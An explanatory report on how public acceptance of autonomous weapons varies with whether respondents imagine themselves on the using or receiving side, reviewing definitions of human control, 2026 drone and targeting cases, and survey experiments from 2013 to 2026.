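# Why acceptance of lethal machine decisions depends on which side people stand on

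## Autonomous weapons, the sides people can stand on, and how acceptance is measured

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Simple ones have defended ships and cities against incoming missiles for years. Since about 2013, governments, lawyers and campaign groups have argued over whether to ban those that target people, without agreeing on a treaty. Public opinion matters in this debate because voters can restrain an army or let it go ahead, and because an old clause in the laws of war gives the public's conscience some legal weight. People's views of these weapons depend a good deal on whether they imagine themselves on the side using them or the side under attack.

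### Degrees of human control

The definition above is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, which covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" means attack). Diplomats have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. It adds that the Pentagon's categories rest mainly on the human operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how advanced the machinery is. So a crude device can be autonomous. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. A commander can switch it off, but while it is on nobody picks its targets.

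At the other end is the remote-controlled weapon, an uncrewed weapon for which a distant human chooses each target. Between the two, AI can be involved to different degrees. AI that advises searches images and other data, proposes targets and perhaps ranks them, but people decide and order the attack. AI that acts on human approval can find a target and carry out the attack, but needs a person's approval before attacking. Specialists call this "human in the loop". AI that acts alone needs no approval. Some weapons of this last kind have a supervisor who can call off an attack ("human on the loop"), but the Pentagon still counts them as autonomous because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects.

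Sources use these labels inconsistently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) equates "on the loop" with the Pentagon's category of supervised autonomous weapons. *Warfare* illustrates the same phrase with a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a human has selected, which would be semi-autonomous under the directive. Supervision can also be limited in practice. A sailor can in principle overrule the Phalanx, the US Navy's missile-defence gun, but the gun reacts far faster than the sailor.

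The degree of human control also depends on the orders operators follow, not only on the hardware. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. A change of orders alone would make it an autonomous weapon. Just Security also describes a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of enemy tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, the directive leaves it unclear whether a human selected those targets.

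Some writers object to the phrase "the machine decides". Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so whenever it kills, a human has decided to kill. Critics reply that nobody made that decision about the particular victim. The dispute matters for polling because "a robot decides who dies" and "a weapon applies a commander's targeting rules" may describe the same device, but there is no reason to expect the same answers to both.

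### What is in use in 2026

Both armies in Ukraine have flown drones with some AI for a while, but mostly for the "last mile", when software steers the final approach to a target that a remote pilot has picked. On 6 July 2026 a different kind of Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that human operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station and pick out its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks. An analyst at a Washington think tank told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

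The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who are not neutral, but it is fairly concrete. The drones had no antennas. They carried a small commercial Nvidia computer with unencrypted memory, so investigators could see the terrain images and target types stored on it. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs of two other drones that had failed to explode. The drone that killed the three people hit a wall on its way in, which complicates the story. No human was steering it, but being killed by an unsteered drone is a little different from being picked out by a machine, and a human did pick the gas station. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting systems.

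The American strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, belong at the advising end. US forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box. A user selects one, the system compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user orders the attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House count reported in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), more than 13,000 in 38 days. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target (Defense One, 2026).

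That requirement may mean little in practice. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock, though the time available for each check depends on how many officers shared the work. On the first day, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; Klare's earlier figure was over 170. The building had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps had not been updated. Officials blamed human error, while Defense One's interpretation is that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them. Both explanations could be true, and as of late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so it remains unclear how much AI was to blame. A survey option such as "a human approves each strike" doesn't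 distinguish careful review from hurried approval.

In July, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive autonomous weapon, but the country is clearly moving in that direction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planning now has deadlines.

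### Five positions, and three meanings of "side"

People can judge the Zaporizhzhia strike from many positions. A Russian in Moscow is a citizen of the using side, which includes the state that deploys the weapon, its public and its forces. The weapon is used in that person's name and may keep a son or brother away from the front. The Russian soldiers who launch the drone, and their commander, have a more immediate stake. Drone pilots have become prime targets in this war, and a drone that needs no pilot leaves the enemy no pilot to target. The commander may also have to answer for what the drone hits.

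The receiving side consists of the people the weapon may be used against or hit by mistake. A Ukrainian soldier is an enemy combatant whom the laws of war allow Russia to attack, and might wonder whether the machine would recognise a surrender. Bubynets was a civilian in the strike area. Somebody in Lisbon who reads about her is an outside observer.

One person can be in several of these positions at once. A resident of Zaporizhzhia is on the receiving side of Russia's drones and a citizen of the using side when Ukraine tests its own. She may dread Russia's drones and welcome Ukraine's without contradicting herself, because she may be judging the war rather than the weapons.

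"Which side" can therefore mean a person's real position, like hers, or an imagined one, as when a survey asks a student in Ohio to suppose that an enemy's drones are attacking American troops. It can also mean loyalty, as when the same student has never been near a battlefield but wants one country to win. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found traces of loyalty in a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI, as were people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States. Neither Ukraine nor Iran was among the nine countries, so the survey contains almost nothing about the people actually under attack in these two wars. Governments sometimes speak for them. Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council in November that the weaponisation of AI had served aggression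 against his country, but a state's argument for its own cause is poor evidence of what parents in Minab think.

### Four things that "acceptance" can mean

Support is backing for a policy or an act, such as a country's use of a particular weapon. Preference is a choice between two weapons, assuming the attack goes ahead. Moral approval is the judgement that using the weapon is right, or at least permissible. Legitimacy concerns the decision and the people who made it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a rightful authority made the decision in an acceptable way. A decision has normative legitimacy if it meets the standards that would make it rightful, which opinion data alone cannot establish.

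A person can prefer an autonomous weapon in a survey without supporting autonomous weapons. Suppose a man thinks his country's war is a crime. A pollster tells him that a strike will happen regardless and asks which weapon the air force should use. He picks the autonomous one because the question describes it as less likely to hit bystanders. A headline that counted him as a supporter of autonomous weapons would be false.

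The survey by Jungherr and colleagues has real examples of the same looseness. It covered six uses of military AI, lethal and non-lethal, with AI advising, acting under human control or acting alone. People who held on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to support fully autonomous lethal force, but that principle did little to predict their support across all six uses combined. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the reverse, and suggest that some respondents regard the technology as both dangerous and necessary, in which case their support is not the same as approval.

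### Survey experiments and odds ratios

An ordinary poll can show that hawkish people like autonomous weapons more, but hawkish people differ from others in many ways, and it is hard to tell which difference matters. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read different versions of a scenario. One group might read that a remote-controlled drone carried out a strike, and the other that an autonomous drone did, with every other word the same. Because assignment is random, a clear gap between the answers of large enough groups must come from the wording. If people favour the human-controlled weapon when the scenario gives no information on how well either performs, that gap is the baseline aversion.

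Researchers often report the gap as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no. In an invented experiment with 500 people in each group, 300 of those who read about a remote-controlled drone approve of the strike and 200 do not, so the odds of approval are 300/200 = 1.5. Of those who read about an autonomous drone, 200 approve and 300 do not, so the odds are 200/300 = 0.67. The odds ratio is 0.67/1.5, or about 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the weapons, and a ratio above 1 would mean higher odds of approval for the autonomous drone.

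Approval fell from 60 to 40 per cent, a drop of a third. The odds ratio of 0.44 does not mean that 56 per cent fewer people approved. The same ratio would describe a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, or from 10 to just under 5, so it is hard to interpret without the percentages. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values, runs from about 0.35 to 0.57. Had the interval included 1, the experiment could not have ruled out that the wording made no difference.

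Researchers can randomly assign respondents to either side of an imagined strike, but they cannot randomly assign people to live in a war zone such as Zaporizhzhia.

### The Martens Clause

Public opinion about weapons matters legally as well as politically because of the Martens Clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens introduced the clause in the preamble to the Hague Convention of 1899, as a compromise in a dispute over fighters who did not qualify as prisoners of war. The modern version is in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs). In cases that no treaty covers, it keeps fighters and civilians under the protection of principles of international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". According to *Martens Clause*, an entry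 in the ICRC's legal casebook, the clause is now customary law.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so their opponents can argue that the clause applies and that widespread revulsion is evidence of what public conscience dictates. The strength of that argument depends on what acceptance can show about legitimacy. The clause doesn't specify whose conscience counts as public, how to measure it, or how lopsided opinion has to be before it dictates anything. It does protect both civilians and combatants, the people a weapon may hit, and their views may differ from those of the citizens on whose behalf it is launched. A claim that the public accepts or rejects autonomous weapons therefore leaves open whose acceptance is meant and what it justifies.

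## Checking what a poll on autonomous weapons asked

Polls on autonomous weapons disagree largely because pollsters ask different questions. The broadest recent evidence is a nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults online in each country from 28 January to 2 March 2026, nearly all of that time before the American strikes on Iran. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

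### Six uses in nine countries

In three of the uses, which kill nobody directly, AI analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommends safe evacuation routes, or controls drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes, suggests attack options during combat, or controls a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield "without human intervention". The last column of the table shows how strongly people agreed, again out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

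| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous defence system | Machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
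| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous defence system came last in every country, though its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. It trailed the most popular use by about 1.2 points in Britain and Germany and by only 0.3 in Taiwan. The order of uses within a country is firmer evidence than the ranking of countries, because people in different places may use a seven-point scale differently. The researchers' own checks suggest that this happened to some extent here.

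Averages also hide disagreement. The American answers on the autonomous system averaged 4.31 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.97. The standard deviation would have been 2 if equal numbers of people had chosen each point. So plenty of Americans answered at both ends of the scale, and it would be misleading to call the public mildly favourable.

The answers in the last two columns seem to conflict. Germans agreed more strongly than anyone else that machines should never decide on life and death, yet they rated a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved slightly above the middle of the scale. Some respondents almost certainly endorsed both. The wording may explain this. The principle concerns life and death, whereas the description of the weapon mentions a defence system, a battlefield and "enemy units", but no deaths. Jungherr and colleagues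 acknowledge that they described a defensive system, and expect that principled opposition would have mattered more for an offensive one.

The table also cannot isolate the effect of human control. The researchers classify the attack-options item as a use with a human in the loop, but in that item AI only makes suggestions. None of the six items describes a weapon that finds a target and then waits for permission. Between the fifth use and the sixth, AI goes from advising to destroying and the human is removed, so it's impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from each change.

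In France, 28.5 per cent of people chose "cannot assess" for every use, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. Women, older people, the less educated and people who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were more likely than others to give no rating. The averages cover only people who gave a rating, so they probably overstate support somewhat.

### Which attitudes went with support

Jungherr and colleagues estimated how support for the six uses varied with each attitude, holding constant the other attitudes, age, gender and education. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society. Each point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, although none of the scale's four questions mentioned weapons. They covered economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters, and threats to humanity. Hawkishness came second,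 at 0.17. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy hardly predicted support across the six uses together, but each point of it went with 0.13 points less support for the autonomous defence system.

Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI also supported its use more. Each additional point of worry about job losses, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity went with 0.10 points more support across the six uses, and 0.15 points more for the autonomous system. The researchers suggest that respondents may find the technology dangerous but necessary, or that people who rate the risks highly may simply regard AI as important, for good and ill.

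Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with most statements and favour the upper end of any scale, which would produce a positive link between almost any two sets of answers. Two other results fit this. Respondents with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, though the researchers had expected them to be less so, and those more opposed in principle to lethal autonomy were very slightly more supportive of the three non-lethal uses. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations, so the finding is weak evidence that fear of AI makes people want autonomous weapons.

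### A different American result in the same month

On 25 February 2026, while Ipsos was still polling, Morning Consult questioned 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon was then in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79 per cent thought that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. On AI-controlled weapons, 21 per cent supported developing and deploying them, 49 per cent wanted to research them without deploying them, and 13 per cent opposed even the research.

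The 21 per cent could be quoted to show that Americans reject autonomous weapons, and the 4.31 out of 7 to show that they accept them. Both figures are sound, but they come from different questions. Ipsos described one defensive system and asked whether its use was appropriate. Morning Consult asked about a national policy and offered an easy middle option, which nearly half chose. An average on a scale also can't be converted into a percentage of supporters.

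In the same poll, 71 per cent agreed that the United States should research AI-controlled weapons to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them. About as many, 70 per cent (21 plus 49), favoured at least research when choosing among the policies, so there is no sign that mentioning enemies increased support. Only a survey experiment that left out the enemies for a random half of the respondents could settle whether it did.

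### The polls of 2013 to 2020

The first of the well-known polls is by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, who put two questions to 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov in May 2013. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the wording. She told respondents that a human controller pilots a drone remotely, while several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions independently, and asked how they felt about the trend. Thirty-nine per cent were strongly opposed and 16 per cent somewhat opposed, which add up to the often-quoted 55 per cent. Twenty-six per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure.

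Half of the respondents read about "lethal robots" and the other half about "robotic weapons". Carpenter reported almost no difference between the two groups in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter*, and concluded that campaigners' language had not created the opposition. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but with about 500 people in each half, she could have missed a shift of four or five percentage points. She also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Opponents most often wrote that machines can't match human judgement, and supporters most often mentioned protecting American troops, although respondents with military ties were more opposed than the general public.

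Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons in 26 countries in December 2018, and found that 61 per cent of people opposed their use in war and 22 per cent supported it. The question, printed in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019), began with the United Nations reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, then contrasted them with drones for which humans select the targets. Ipsos repeated the question in 28 countries in December 2020. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign that paid for the polls, reported 62 per cent against and 21 per cent in favour. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives 61 per cent against, a difference too small to matter. Human Rights Watch also reported a much higher figure, 75 per cent opposed among people "with a firm opinion",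 which leaves out the 17 per cent who were unsure.

The global average combined countries with very different views. In 2018 half of the Indian respondents supported the weapons, while Israelis were evenly split, with 41 per cent on each side. In Japan 14 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent opposed, because so many people didn't know. The samples from India, China and several other countries overrepresented richer people with internet access. Some national figures also changed considerably between polls. Israeli opposition on the same question was 53 per cent in 2020, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, up twelve points from 2018.

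Comparing the 62 per cent opposed in 2020 with the averages for 2026 can't show whether the public has become more accepting of autonomous weapons, because the surveys asked different questions. The 2020 question was about using the weapons "in war" and followed a reminder that they raised moral and legal issues, while the 2026 question described them in a defensive role. The public may have become more accepting after years of drone war in Ukraine, but these surveys aren't evidence of it.

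### Whether a scenario can push an answer too far

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether arguments that politicians might make for autonomous weapons would reduce opposition like that in Carpenter's poll. In his survey experiment, published in 2016, Americans who read no such argument opposed the weapons by 48 per cent to 38. Support was higher among those who read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in conflict with the Martens Clause.

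Carpenter replied on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva that leading questions can extract almost any answer. Horowitz had included no scenario in which the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians, although people in her own survey had raised these worries. Her main objection was that he hadn't measured conscience. She argued that conscience holds people back from useful acts, so telling them how useful an act is only shows how many will drop their objection. For comparison, she cited polls on torture, in which a majority of Americans still opposed it even when the scenario favoured it.

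Horowitz conceded that he had not tested a scenario in which autonomous weapons were worse than the alternatives, and said he expected one to increase opposition. But he denied that he had tried to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about these weapons, so their answers to a question asked without context are instinctive reactions that may change once politicians and campaigners begin to argue. His longer reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016), adds that the clause does not restrict conscience to judgements made without weighing consequences.

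Carpenter is right that the experiment supports little. Scenarios that only praise a weapon can't show what people would think after hearing both sides, and a rise in support after praise doesn't prove acceptance. She is less convincing when she treats a bare question as neutral. Her question compared the weapons with drones that have a human controller, which draws attention to the missing human. People who know nothing about a weapon also imagine what it is like, often from films, an effect that Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call "Terminator Bias".

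Horowitz is right that an opinion that shifts after a sentence or two is a poor basis for saying what the public conscience dictates. He wants a high bar for claiming either that a weapon violates the public conscience or that it doesn't. Still, a changed answer doesn't prove that no conscience was involved, because people can change their answer while keeping the same moral view. For example, a woman might oppose autonomous weapons because she believes they would kill more bystanders, then accept them on learning that they would kill fewer.

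Millar and Moon illustrate another drawback of scenarios with an invented question about whether your government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People can answer it without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have a view on terrorism. A question about autonomous weapons that protect troops has the same problem, since many other weapons protect troops. Naming terrorists or endangered soldiers may also make people angry. In one experiment that Millar and Moon describe, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager wanted harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence. The participants weren't judging weapons, so the result only makes the worry plausible. Horowitz pointed out the opposite problem, that people who dislike all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. Pollsters can deal with both problems by also asking the same people, or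 a randomly chosen second group, about a remote-controlled weapon that does the same job.

### Which opinions should hold

Horowitz later returned to the question of which opinions can move. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, argue that the stability of a person's attitude depends on two things: whether it is a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or the outcomes of using it. Together these give four kinds of reasoning. Four invented opponents show the difference:

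- Anna believes it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, however well it performs.
- Ben feels just as strongly, but about civilians, and expects these weapons to kill more of them.
- Carla finds the idea of an unmanned killer unpleasant without thinking it immoral.
- Dev has no moral objection and doubts that the things will work.

Anna's opposition should be the most stable, because no test result bears on it. Dev's should be the least stable, since a few good trials would answer his objection. Ben and Carla are harder to place. Ben could become a committed supporter if he came to believe that the weapons spared civilians, so strong conviction doesn't guarantee a fixed opinion. Carla may get used to the machines, or never think about them again. This ranking is an inference from the framework rather than a measured result. In two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral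 conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on protecting civilians.

Most polls don't separate people who share Anna's objection from people who share Ben's. The 2020 Ipsos poll comes closest. Among opponents, 66 per cent said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, or about 41 per cent of all respondents. That is a rough upper limit on the share who think like Anna, since people chose from a list of reasons and could pick more than one. In the Morning Consult poll, 75 per cent said AI was not *yet* reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight, which is Dev's reason or Ben's. Many of the same people must also have said that a human should always decide.

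### Five things to check in a poll

1. What definition did respondents read? "AI in war" covers satellite analysis as well as killing, and "enemy units" may not bring people to mind.
2. What was the weapon compared with? Without a remote-controlled weapon in the same role, the answers mix views on autonomy with views on war.
3. Did the question name an enemy? If it did, part of the answer concerns that enemy.
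4. Which benefits or harms did it mention? If it gave only one side, look for a randomly chosen group that read neither.
5. Who answered, when, and who paid? Check how many said "don't know", and whether the percentage leaves them out.

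## Comparing the side that uses the weapon with the side it is used against

Most polls on autonomous weapons don't tell respondents whether their side is using the weapon or being targeted by it. Carpenter and Ipsos asked about such weapons in war generally, and Jungherr and colleagues varied how lethal the AI was and how autonomously it acted, but not whom it was used against. A few researchers have varied the side, but they measured different things, and only one group directly asked people which weapon they would rather face.

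### The same question from both ends

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank at the University of British Columbia, ran an online poll in 14 languages and published the results as *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015). Two questions compared lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) with remotely operated weapons systems (ROWS). Both explained that LAWS decide to use lethal force "without human input", while ROWS need a person to decide. One question supposed that LAWS had become available to the respondent's own country, and asked whether in a war the respondent would "support the use of LAWS over Remotely Operated Weapons Systems (ROWS)". The other supposed that an attacking country had LAWS, and asked whether the respondent would "rather be under attack by LAWS" than by ROWS. Respondents got the two questions in random order.

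Seventy-one per cent did not support LAWS over ROWS for their own country, and 60 per cent would rather be attacked by ROWS. The remaining 29 and 40 per cent favoured LAWS, didn't mind who or what made the decision, or weren't sure. So people were averse to autonomy on both sides, and more so when their own country used the weapon. Simple self-interest would predict more aversion when the weapon is used against them.

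Part of the 11-point gap may come from the wording of the answers. People who rejected LAWS for their own country chose "No, I would not support LAWS to be used over ROWS", which a pacifist who opposes both weapons could also choose. The matching answer about being attacked was "No, I'd rather be under attack by ROWS than LAWS", which states a preference between the two. Someone who finds that choice absurd may well answer "indifferent" or "not sure" instead. The initiative nevertheless summarised the 71 per cent who rejected LAWS for their own country as people who would rather it used ROWS.

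The poll also gave people little self-interested reason to choose the autonomous weapon. The alternative was a remote-controlled drone, which already keeps its operator away from the fighting, and in 2015 few people would have thought of drone operators as targets. Choosing the autonomous weapon therefore saved hardly any of their own soldiers. Self-interest would have favoured it much more strongly if the alternative had been to send infantry. People may also feel answerable for what their own army does, while those under attack may have more urgent worries than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

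The sample is a bigger problem. Volunteers spread the survey, and anybody could take it. By the time of the report, 1,002 people had responded, with an average age of 34. The United States (203), Canada (167), South Korea (100), Mexico (63) and Britain (50) supplied 583 of them, and the other 419 came from 49 countries, an average of fewer than nine each. The initiative acknowledged in its *2015 Report* (2015) that it did not have representative numbers from all 54 countries. People who choose to answer a survey on robot ethics have probably thought about killer robots before. The questions also stressed the missing human and gave no information about accuracy, even though Millar and Moon, who were both worried about framing, worked on the poll.

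The 71 and 60 per cent figures therefore describe about a thousand volunteers. The gap between them is slightly more reliable because the same people answered both questions, but a random sample might not show it.

Fifty-six per cent of the same respondents said that nobody should develop or use autonomous weapons, but 85 per cent opposed using them for offensive purposes. The 29-point difference consists of people who would allow development, either for defence only or without any use. Respondents evidently distinguish between their country attacking and their country defending itself, although the question about going to war mentioned neither.

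### When other countries build them first

Gallup and the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 American adults online from 25 April to 5 May 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48 per cent opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and 39 per cent supported it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. The poll did not ask them to imagine being attacked by such weapons.

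That is a large change for one added condition. Opposition fell by a third, while the share without an opinion hardly moved (13 per cent, then 15). According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), strong support roughly doubled, rising 13 points to 25 per cent. The headline is a little misleading, because Vigers and Lall describe a question about "other nations", not China, so Gallup's poll doesn't measure opinion about China specifically.

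Fear of attack seems to be only part of the explanation. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. But *AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment on 2,500 Americans in which support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. Few Americans expect an ally's weapons to be used against them. Perhaps some people think that refusing to build such a weapon achieves nothing once anyone has it, or perhaps a friendly country's programme makes the weapon seem respectable.

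News of foreign competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their own country to have the weapon while it exists and also want a treaty against it, as many do with nuclear weapons. Quoting only one of these preferences would give an incomplete account of public opinion.

Gallup's respondents were on the using side throughout, so these results do not show what people think of being hit. The added condition only reminded them that the United States might one day be on the receiving side. Their answers show that opposition to one's own country's weapons is often conditional. It may be firmer among the 32 per cent who still objected, though some of them may simply doubt that the weapons would help. The survey ended nine months before the American strikes on Iran, so it does not measure opinion in late 2026.

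### In command of Country A, or of Japan

In *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, Arai and Matsumoto (2023) asked Japanese respondents to choose between sending soldiers and sending autonomous weapons on behalf of Country A, which is fighting in a city in Country B. Sending soldiers would cause 10 casualties among A's combatants, 100 among B's combatants and 100 among B's civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would cause none for A and 100 in total for B. A second version replaced the autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones. A third, homeland version kept the autonomous weapons but replaced Country A with Japan, acting in self-defence. Every respondent answered all three versions.

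| Scenario (June 2022, 445 people) | Would use the weapons | Would not | Difficult to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, autonomous weapons | 48.8% | 24.0% | 27.2% |
| Country A, remote-controlled weapons | 57.1% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Japan in self-defence, autonomous weapons | 58.4% | 19.8% | 21.8% |

Moving from an anonymous country to Japan raised the use of autonomous weapons by about ten points, slightly more than the eight-point gap between autonomous and remote-controlled weapons in Country A. Arai and Matsumoto report that neither gap is statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with their numbers. With 445 answers to each question, a ten-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, even if one treats the answers as coming from separate groups of people, and twice the standard error is normally enough for significance. Because the same people answered each question,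 the comparison should be even more precise.

The gap is probably real for these respondents, but its meaning is less clear. The homeland version changed both whose army was fighting and why, so the gap could reflect loyalty to Japan, approval of self-defence, or both. Respondents also saw every version, and some may have adjusted their answers to look consistent, or made them differ just because the question had changed.

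The 48.8 per cent doesn't measure baseline aversion either, because the alternative was to send soldiers and cause 210 casualties instead of 100, a comparison that favours any weapon. Even so, half of the sample did not choose the autonomous weapons. Some apparently didn't accept the premise. Thirty-seven per cent believed that using the weapons would increase civilian casualties in Country B, although on the scenario's figures those casualties could not exceed 100, the number that soldiers would cause. Of this group, 41 per cent would use the weapons, compared with 78 per cent of those who expected civilian casualties to fall. These respondents had all passed quality checks, which led Arai and Matsumoto to discard 755 of 1,200 responses.

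Among the 217 respondents who would use autonomous weapons for Country A, 101 gave fewer casualties among A's combatants as their reason and 79 gave fewer among B's civilians. The difference could be due to chance. But the scenario spared ten people on A's side and a hundred on B's, so if respondents had considered only the number of lives saved, one might have expected many more to choose B's civilians. No one in the study could answer as a resident of Country B.

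### Whether people hold both armies to one standard

The Japanese scenario raises a question that researchers have studied with human soldiers, which is whether people judge the same act more favourably when the side in the right does it. Traditional just war theory, which underlies much of the modern law of war, treats soldiers on both sides as moral equals. Politicians are responsible for starting a war, and a soldier who keeps to the rules does no wrong by fighting in it. Revisionist philosophers disagree. They compare a soldier in a war of aggression to an armed robber, who can't plead self-defence when the homeowner fights back.

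Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, tested which view Americans hold. In August 2014 they gave each of 750 people one of five news stories about a war between two invented countries, Eastland and Westria. In one story, Eastland invades Westria without provocation. In another, it strikes back after Westria invades. In both, Eastland's soldiers assault a military base and kill 500 Westrian soldiers, and no civilian deaths are reported. When Eastland was defending itself, 63 per cent said its soldiers had acted ethically, compared with 22 per cent when it was the aggressor.

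Whether the war was just affected how respondents judged even a massacre. In two further stories, Eastland's soldiers executed 48 unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers. Thirty-four per cent of respondents called the soldiers' conduct ethical when the war was just, compared with 17 per cent when it was unjust. In the unjust war, the massacre did not significantly change the ratings, because most respondents condemned the soldiers even without it.

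Other experiments found the same double standard. Watkins and Goodwin (2019) recruited Americans online for *A fundamental asymmetry in judgments of soldiers at war*, which they also describe in Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality?*. More than half of the participants agreed that one should judge soldiers only by what they do. But when given specific cases, such as a soldier shooting an enemy who is running away from a firefight, participants found the act much more defensible if the soldier's side had the just cause. They judged the most extreme acts the same for both sides, rating defiling corpses equally bad and protecting enemy civilians equally good, though a seven-point scale may be too coarse to pick up small differences there.

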